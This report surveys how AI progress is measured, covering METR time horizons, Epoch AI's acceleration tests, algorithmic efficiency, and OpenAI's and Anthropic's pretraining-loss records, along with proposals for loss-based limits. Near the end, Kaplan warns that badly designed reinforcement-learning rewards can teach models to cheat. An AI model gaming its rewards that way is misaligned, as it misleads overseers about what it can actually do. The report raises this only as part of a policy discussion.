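Some AI discoveries have already led to others. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Its construction beat his limit by raising the power of n from 1 to about 1 + 10⁻³⁸. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved this to 1.014, and someone has since claimed 1.034, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. The Riemann proof has a wider but one-time effect, because it confirmed the many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis was true.

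Mathematicians may be slow to build on the methods of the Riemann proof. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge concedes that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. AI systems may be able to reuse such methods sooner than people can. Nobody has yet measured how much one AI proof shortens the work on the next.

Discoveries can also attract money for more discoveries. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing to run its strongest model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. This is feedback, but it works through investors' money and the rivalry between the two companies.

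The most important feedback for AI's own growth would be a discovery that makes training cheaper. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing in AI, so a faster practical method would improve every later model. The new exponent does not provide one, but an earlier AI discovery did on a small scale. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to speed up one matrix routine by 23%, which cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%. The cost of training leading models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, so a 1% saving is tiny compared with the growth in spending.

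## The length of tasks that AI agents can finish, compared with the growth of computing

The surge in AI discoveries covers only a few months, but METR's measurements of agentic capability go back to the models of 2019. METR measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons have grown faster than the supply of chips. That alone does not show that the methods improved, because developers have also concentrated more chips on each model.

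### From human working times to a single number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon using 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times as fast takes eight hours.

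Kwa and colleagues first timed skilled people, who had about five years of relevant experience on average but did not know the particular task. They recorded more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than the ordinary mean. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such timings.

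Each AI agent, meaning a model together with software that lets it use tools, then attempted each task about eight times. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and its odds of success fall by a factor of four whenever tasks become five times as long, it succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 80% horizons were one-sixth to one-quarter as long as 50% horizons.

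A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and sometimes completed the rest.

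### Doubling times since 2019

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. An exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But o3 was significantly above the trend, so growth might already have been speeding up.

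METR (2026) revised the estimates in January with 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the earlier set. The table gives doubling times for both sets of tasks, with confidence intervals where METR published them. The last column converts the revised figures to yearly growth.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
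|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in the later periods. The revision made recent growth look even faster because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The estimated horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the change in the trend comes from the choice of tasks.

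How long a task takes people is uncertain, particularly if few people attempted it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed less because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope.

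METR's stronger testers may have taken the harder tasks, though this has not been tested. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than METR's figures show.

### Where the tasks run out

The error ranges have widened as agents have improved. The first four estimates below come from METR's January revision. The last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took it from METR's website. It reflects a correction METR made to its curve fitting in March, so it is not exactly comparable with the first four.

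| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The top of the range for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom. At the doubling times METR found for recent models, horizons take 11 to 16 months to grow 13-fold. The estimate therefore cannot show whether Opus 4.6 was far ahead of the trend or slightly behind it. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

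To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the longest tasks. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so few of the long tasks have reliable lengths. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

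METR published a new evaluation in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

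### A higher growth rate or a rising one

Growth can speed up without continuing to accelerate. Suppose a score has been rising by 6 points a year. A new method might lift it by 10 points once, after which it again gains 6 a year. Or the method might permanently raise the yearly gain to 14 points. Or the gain might keep increasing, to 14 points in the first year, 18 in the second and 22 in the third. Only this last pattern keeps accelerating, as growth driven by self-sustaining feedback would. After two years it is only 4 points ahead of a steady gain of 14 a year, a difference that a noisy test could miss.

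Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures, using models released since 2023. One is a straight line. Another is two independent lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A third can have a break at any date, and the other five bend upwards continuously, including a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, and repeated this with one more data point each time. This favours curves that predict well over curves that only fit past data closely.

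Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The pair of lines predicted these three measures best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. But several of the continuously bending curves also predicted individual measures well, so this comparison could not rule out continuing acceleration.

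The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, giving them only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward the model automatically during training, so the acceleration may be weaker in other fields.

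Later data suggest that the rate of improvement increased once and then stayed roughly constant. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the highest ECI score had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the ECI. By this rule, linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. A rise of 14 points a year would double the horizon every 130 days, which is close to METR's figure for models from 2023 and slower than its 89 days for models from 2024.

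A new training method can also raise the growth rate temporarily. Suppose developers spend 1% of their training computation on teaching models to reason, and increase this amount 50-fold a year while the total grows fivefold. Reasoning's share of the total rises to 10% after one year and 100% after two. From then on, computation for reasoning can grow only as fast as the total. If the rapid increase in computation for reasoning caused the faster progress, progress should slow again unless developers find another method.

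### Capability compared with training computation

The length of tasks that AI agents can finish has grown faster than most measures of computing infrastructure. The first three rows below repeat Epoch AI's figures for AI chips and training, and the others come from METR's two sets of estimates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip price-performance since 2023 | 1.5 times | 20 months |
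| Computing capacity added each quarter since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Computation used to train leading language models since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Time horizon, 2019 to early 2025 | 3.4 times | 6.8 months |
| Time horizon, models from 2023 | 6.9 times | 4.3 months |
| Time horizon, models from 2024 | 17 times | 2.9 months |

These growth rates cannot be subtracted from one another, because doubling the length of a task is a different thing from doubling the number of chips. The change in the relationship is more informative. Between 2019 and early 2025, each doubling of training computation went with about three-quarters of a doubling in time horizon. For models from 2024 it went with about 1.8 doublings. Training computation kept growing fivefold a year throughout, so its growth cannot by itself explain why progress sped up. METR reached the same conclusion about the faster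 recent progress of Anthropic's models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Infrastructure explains none of the change in speed, but it may explain much of the earlier growth and may still be contributing as much as before. Reasoning models also use far more computation to answer a question than earlier models did, and the figures for training do not include this computation.

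A more direct test is to compare old and new models trained with the same amount of computation. If the newer model is better, the improvement must come from something else, such as better algorithms or data. Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency instead, which is how much less computation a new method needs to match an old one.

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency from more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. The computation needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), so efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. If training computation also grows fivefold a year, the combined effect equals a 14-fold annual increase in computation with unchanged methods. Physical computing accounts for about three-fifths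 of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also concluded that more computation had contributed more than better algorithms.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) dispute what such figures mean in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier estimates implied that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation.

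Suppose an old method needs C^1.25 units of computation to match what a new method does with C. If the new method uses 10,000 units, the old one needs 100,000, so the new method is 10 times as efficient. At 100 million units, the old method needs 10 billion, so the new one is 100 times as efficient. A developer who moved from the smaller scale to the larger would measure a tenfold rise in algorithmic efficiency from buying more chips, although nobody had invented anything new. A researcher who tested both methods only at the smaller scale would miss this rise.

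If Gundlach and colleagues are right, nobody can cleanly separate progress due to infrastructure from progress due to algorithms, because some algorithms help only when a lot of computing is available. Both studies also measure how well models predict text and stop in 2023, before the first reasoning models, so they cannot show how much of the later gain in time horizons came from better methods.

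### Capability for the same running cost

An agent can also do better because its user spends more on running it. METR's time-horizon tests do not hold this spending fixed. METR limits how much text an agent may read and write, and checks whether the limit was high enough to measure what each model can do. A longer horizon can therefore reflect a better model, more spending, or both.

METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more with smaller budgets, and the person achieves more with larger ones. The budget covers human working time, the cost of running the agent, and the computing used for experiments.

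METR estimated how much work went into speed gains in the nanoGPT speed contest, in which volunteers cut the time needed to train a small language model. It concluded that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR based this on interviews with two leading contributors and, separately, on an AI model's estimates, and it considers the figure very uncertain.

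Six AI models started from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no verified improvements, while the later models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1% and 1.5%. Larger budgets cannot explain the difference, since all six models had the same spending limit. The best expenditure horizon was still only $3,300, which would buy about 1.3% of extra speed at the human price. The people who set these records had already found many of the easy improvements before the agents started.

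### More agents and abler agents

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's index. More agents can finish more tasks, but whether they can also finish harder tasks depends on why a single agent fails at them.

If an agent succeeds at random in one of ten attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 65% of the time. If a computer can recognise the correct answer, more chips therefore raise capability as well as output. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. Unlimited attempts with perfect checking would raise its success rate across all the tasks near its horizon only from about half to about two-thirds. To go further, it would need better abilities, or at least a different approach. Where no computer can recognise the correct answer, repetition only produces more answers for a person to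 check.

OpenAI's internal records show that agents are being used more and have become more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Running more copies of the same agent on more tasks would not raise these rates.

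The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. Success on the two-to-four-hour tasks had risen more slowly, by an average of about 10% a month since March. So most of October's increase probably came from running agents more, or from using more expensive ones, rather than from a higher success rate.

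The amount of agent work is a poor measure of research output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays of agent time for each human workday but did not show that this produced 3.1 times as much research. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's researchers also had much more computing by then, which could also explain the rise. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

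### Whether human time is a sensible scale

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but objected to the graph's vertical axis, which measures a task's difficulty by how long an expert needs to finish it. Time can be a poor measure of difficulty, since copying out a dictionary by hand takes a person months but a computer can copy it instantly.

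METR avoids the most obvious cases by requiring each task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Human time also predicts difficulty for AI well, which an arbitrary scale would not do. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, a straight line relating the logarithm of human time to the average success of all models accounts for 83% of the variation.

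However, multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor does not raise its difficulty by a fixed amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and compared it with the time people take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

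This could explain part of the measured acceleration, because the leading models crossed the easy stretch in less than two years. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and METR put the first full version of o1 at about 40 minutes in December 2024. But it cannot explain the fast growth since then, which was entirely above the easy stretch. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

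Small reductions in an agent's error rate can also lengthen its time horizon greatly when the rate is already low. If an agent has a 10% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task, its 50% horizon is 6.6 hours. Reducing the chance to 1% raises the horizon to 69 hours, and reducing it to 0.1% raises it to 693. An agent that noticed and repaired all its mistakes would have an infinite horizon without being infinitely capable. Time horizons could therefore grow hyperbolically for a while even if the underlying skills improved steadily, so hyperbolic growth in horizons would be weak evidence of feedback.

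### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

A second criticism, from Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are too artificial to show whether AI could replace workers. Witkin also argues that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Computers score the tasks, agents don't have to deal with anyone else, and few tasks penalize mistakes or limit resources. Witkin acknowledges that METR was open about these features.

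Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their success rates improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the set. If messiness made horizons ten times shorter at every date, the growth rate would be unchanged, and with a doubling time of 131 days, agents would reach any given horizon about 14 months later. But even the messiest tasks had answers that a computer could score, so the results provide little evidence about work that needs judgment.

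METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code that recent agents had written and that had passed automatic tests. The people who maintain the software projects rejected roughly half of it, so passing the tests was not enough to make the code useful.

Naam argues that the problem is much larger than this. He compares predictions based on time horizons with records of how agents perform inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he finds a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. For OpenAI, he first raised the success rates to allow for unclear requests, unsolvable tasks and broken tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR's time horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates imply, so the gap is widening.

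Part of the gap arises because the two groups compare AI with different people. METR's testers are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's researchers usually know theirs. In an experiment with METR's software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems, and AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, this difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam acknowledges the effect but puts it at no more than tenfold, which would leave a gap of at least about threefold.

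The success rate chosen also matters. Its effect can be roughly estimated from OpenAI's figures by treating the two ranges of task length as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing METR's type of curve through both points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
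| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, only slightly slower than the 4.3 months METR found for models from 2023. The 80% horizon hardly grew. Both 80% figures, and the 50% figure for March, rely on extending the curve to much shorter tasks than those in the data, so their exact values are not very reliable. Still, the difference in growth between the two horizons shows how Naam can find slow progress in the same records in which OpenAI finds that success on long tasks doubled.

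Failures that have nothing to do with length could produce this pattern. If 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to complete, an agent needs a 94% success rate on the rest to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%. As agents improved, the 50% horizon would then rise quickly while the 80% horizon lagged. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but it depends on an uncertain estimate of how common they are. Researchers may also give better agents harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

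Naam's evidence is still a serious objection to reading time horizons as the length of job that a company can hand over to an agent. Someone who has to check each result and repair the failures cares about reliability, and an agent that succeeds 46% of the time on a three-hour task is not reliable enough. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs trained models. A single time horizon for all research work averages over these differences.

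## OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text

Tests made of tasks stop showing progress once models can do most of the tasks, which makes a long record hard to keep. AI developers have an older measure without this problem, called pretraining loss, which is a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text. It is named after the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss had barely moved for years, then fell quickly in 2026. It may have fallen because AI had begun to speed up its own development, or because OpenAI had caught up on work it had put off.

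### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the researcher looks up the probability it gave to the fourth. The researcher does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity.

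Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.15. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is 3.16 in this example. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

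A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable tokens take few bits to record. Dividing the loss by 0.693 gives the number of bits per token. A million tokens would take 1.31 million bits at a loss of 0.91 and 1.10 million at a loss of 0.76, which is 16% less. Pachocki therefore describes pretraining as building a compressor.

### Pachocki's case for a common measure

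Pachocki argues that loss stays informative as models improve, while each benchmark is useful only for a limited range of models. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had little room left to measure improvement by the time of GPT-4, and today's tests would reveal very little about GPT-2. He also argues that new abilities have appeared as loss fell, though no one knew in advance which ability would appear at which level of loss.

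| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model he does not name | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving open mathematics problems |

He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

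The test text is OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data make code a poor guide to their general ability.

A fall of 0.1 in loss raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 10%, whatever the starting point. The formula doesn't show how much ability that adds.

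### The break in February 2026

In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased model with an even lower loss.

The earlier line averages a fast decline and a much slower one. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, then almost stopped falling. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives a loss of 0.902 for o3, which OpenAI released two years after GPT-4. The much larger GPT-4.5 reached 0.876, but Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

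The fast fall in 2026 therefore followed a standstill. Over the whole record, loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, an average of about 0.06 a year. The recent pace is nearly three times that average, which is still fast but less striking than a factor of seven. Fitting a second straight line also means assuming a constant pace after the break, and less than a year of data is too little to show whether the pace is still rising.

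Anthropic's record has a similar flat stretch. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. According to IT之家, the curve shows almost no difference between Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own test data and units.

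### What scaling laws predict

Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation for training. The usual formula for this relationship, called a scaling law, is

L = E + A/C^α

L is the loss, C is the computation used for training, and A and α are constants. E is the floor, the part of the loss that no model could remove because the text is partly unpredictable. For example, a programmer's choice of variable name is somewhat arbitrary.

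More computation reduces only the part of the loss above the floor, and each fivefold increase removes the same fraction of that part. Suppose the floor E is 0.3, the exponent α is 0.1 and training computation grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for leading models. Starting from 0.91, loss falls by 0.091 in the first year, 0.077 in the second and 0.066 in the third. Exponential growth in computation therefore produces ever smaller falls in loss. Making loss fall faster would require much faster growth in computation, or better training methods or data.

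Rearranging the formula gives the increase in computation that would have produced a given fall with unchanged methods:

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/α)

At the recent pace METR measured, loss falls from 0.88 to 0.76 in about nine months. The table converts this fall using an α of 0.1 and two possible floors for the loss.

| Floor E | Loss above the floor, before and after | Equivalent increase in computation |
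|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 and 0.46 | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 0.28 and 0.16 | 270 times |

If computation grew fivefold a year, it would increase by a factor of only about 3.4 in nine months. Better methods or an unusually large increase in computation would have to explain the remaining factor, which is about 3 with the lower floor and nearly 80 with the higher one. The published losses are therefore compatible with either a modest improvement or a very large one.

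Nobody outside OpenAI can narrow this down much. Pachocki acknowledges that the floor is unknown. It is presumably below 0.68, since he expects models to get that far, but both values in the table fit that limit. The choice of α matters as much as the floor, because halving α squares both answers, to about 100 and more than 70,000. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. Researchers could estimate both constants from such a plot if it included enough models trained by the same method.

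As loss approaches its floor, progress will appear to slow even if models keep improving quickly. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss near the floor to bring larger gains in ability.

### Whether the shape is an artefact

According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Several features of the test could distort the curve.

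A model's loss depends partly on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokenizer, but OpenAI introduced one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o in 2024. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that vocabulary size changes the loss even when two models are equally capable. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens. The same total error, spread over fewer tokens, would raise the loss from 0.91 to 0.96. GPT-4o's total error would then have to be 5% lower than GPT-4's for the two models to have the same loss.

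If OpenAI did not correct for the change of tokenizer, its record understates how much the models improved during the standstill. Adding back a hidden gain of 0.05 would nearly double the pace before 2026 and reduce METR's ratio from seven to about four. But the switch came almost two years before the break, so it cannot explain the fast fall after the break unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes in the text, instead of the number of tokens, would remove the problem. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested this for comparisons between companies.

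The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the average is less certain. If the error on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the set contains 100,000 tokens, the standard error of the average is about 0.006. Tokens in the same program resemble one another, so the true uncertainty would be larger. But the standard error would have to be many times 0.006 to produce a fall of 0.12 by chance, especially since every model is tested on the same text.

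A change in training data is harder to rule out. Adding more code to the training mix makes a model better at predicting code, even if it gets no better at anything else. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the code in the snapshot, later models trained on similar output might also predict it unusually well.

As a partial check, Microsoft tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code with the same tokenizer, with OpenAI's permission. The loss was 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This similarity makes it less likely that some peculiarity of OpenAI's training data explains its recent models' scores. A measurement artefact may well have exaggerated the sevenfold ratio, but it probably did not create the whole acceleration.

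### Investment, delayed research and automation

OpenAI is in the best position to know why loss fell faster. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He was arguing that AI will soon transform this research, so he had little reason to understate its role so far.

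Events before the break support his account. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor. Continuing the old trend would have required about 10^27 operations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would have taken at least 200,000, and probably more, of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and it had found that teaching models to reason was a cheaper way to improve them. Before anyone outside OpenAI saw the loss data, Epoch AI's researchers had predicted a pause followed by a catch-up, because they expected the scaling of pretraining to resume with GPT-6.

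OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and then used the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default until someone offers a better explanation, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

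A backlog of unapplied improvements can produce a sharp bend in the trend without any change in the underlying pace. For example, research and new chips might make it possible to lower loss by 0.04 every year. If a developer applies none of these gains for two years, then catches up completely over the next nine months, loss falls by 0.11 in those nine months. That is about 0.15 a year, almost exactly the pace METR found. Once the developer has used up the backlog, the pace drops back to 0.04 a year. If AI research were speeding itself up, the pace should hold or increase, so the next year or two of data should help show which explanation is right.

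Computing capacity may not be the main factor at every company. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed to stay on the old trend.

Pachocki expects feedback in the future and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, because the model with a loss of about 0.76 suddenly began solving open mathematics problems one after another. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and models with lower loss are better at finding clever ideas. Growth would then reinforce itself, though the feedback might not be strong enough on its own to make growth accelerate. Pachocki concedes that AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics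 does, and experiments take computing time however good the ideas are. The published losses do not separate the contributions of ideas, staff and chips, so they cannot be used to measure how strong the feedback is.

### Gains that loss does not register

After pretraining, developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Loss does not measure what a model gains from this training or from reasoning in writing before it answers. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

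| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o in capability, though their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but scores below both reasoning models. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan warns that such a limit would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat.

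The same gap weakens the link between a loss of 0.76 and the surge in mathematics. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but points out that nearly everything about these models was improving at once, so the timing does not prove that lower loss caused the surge.

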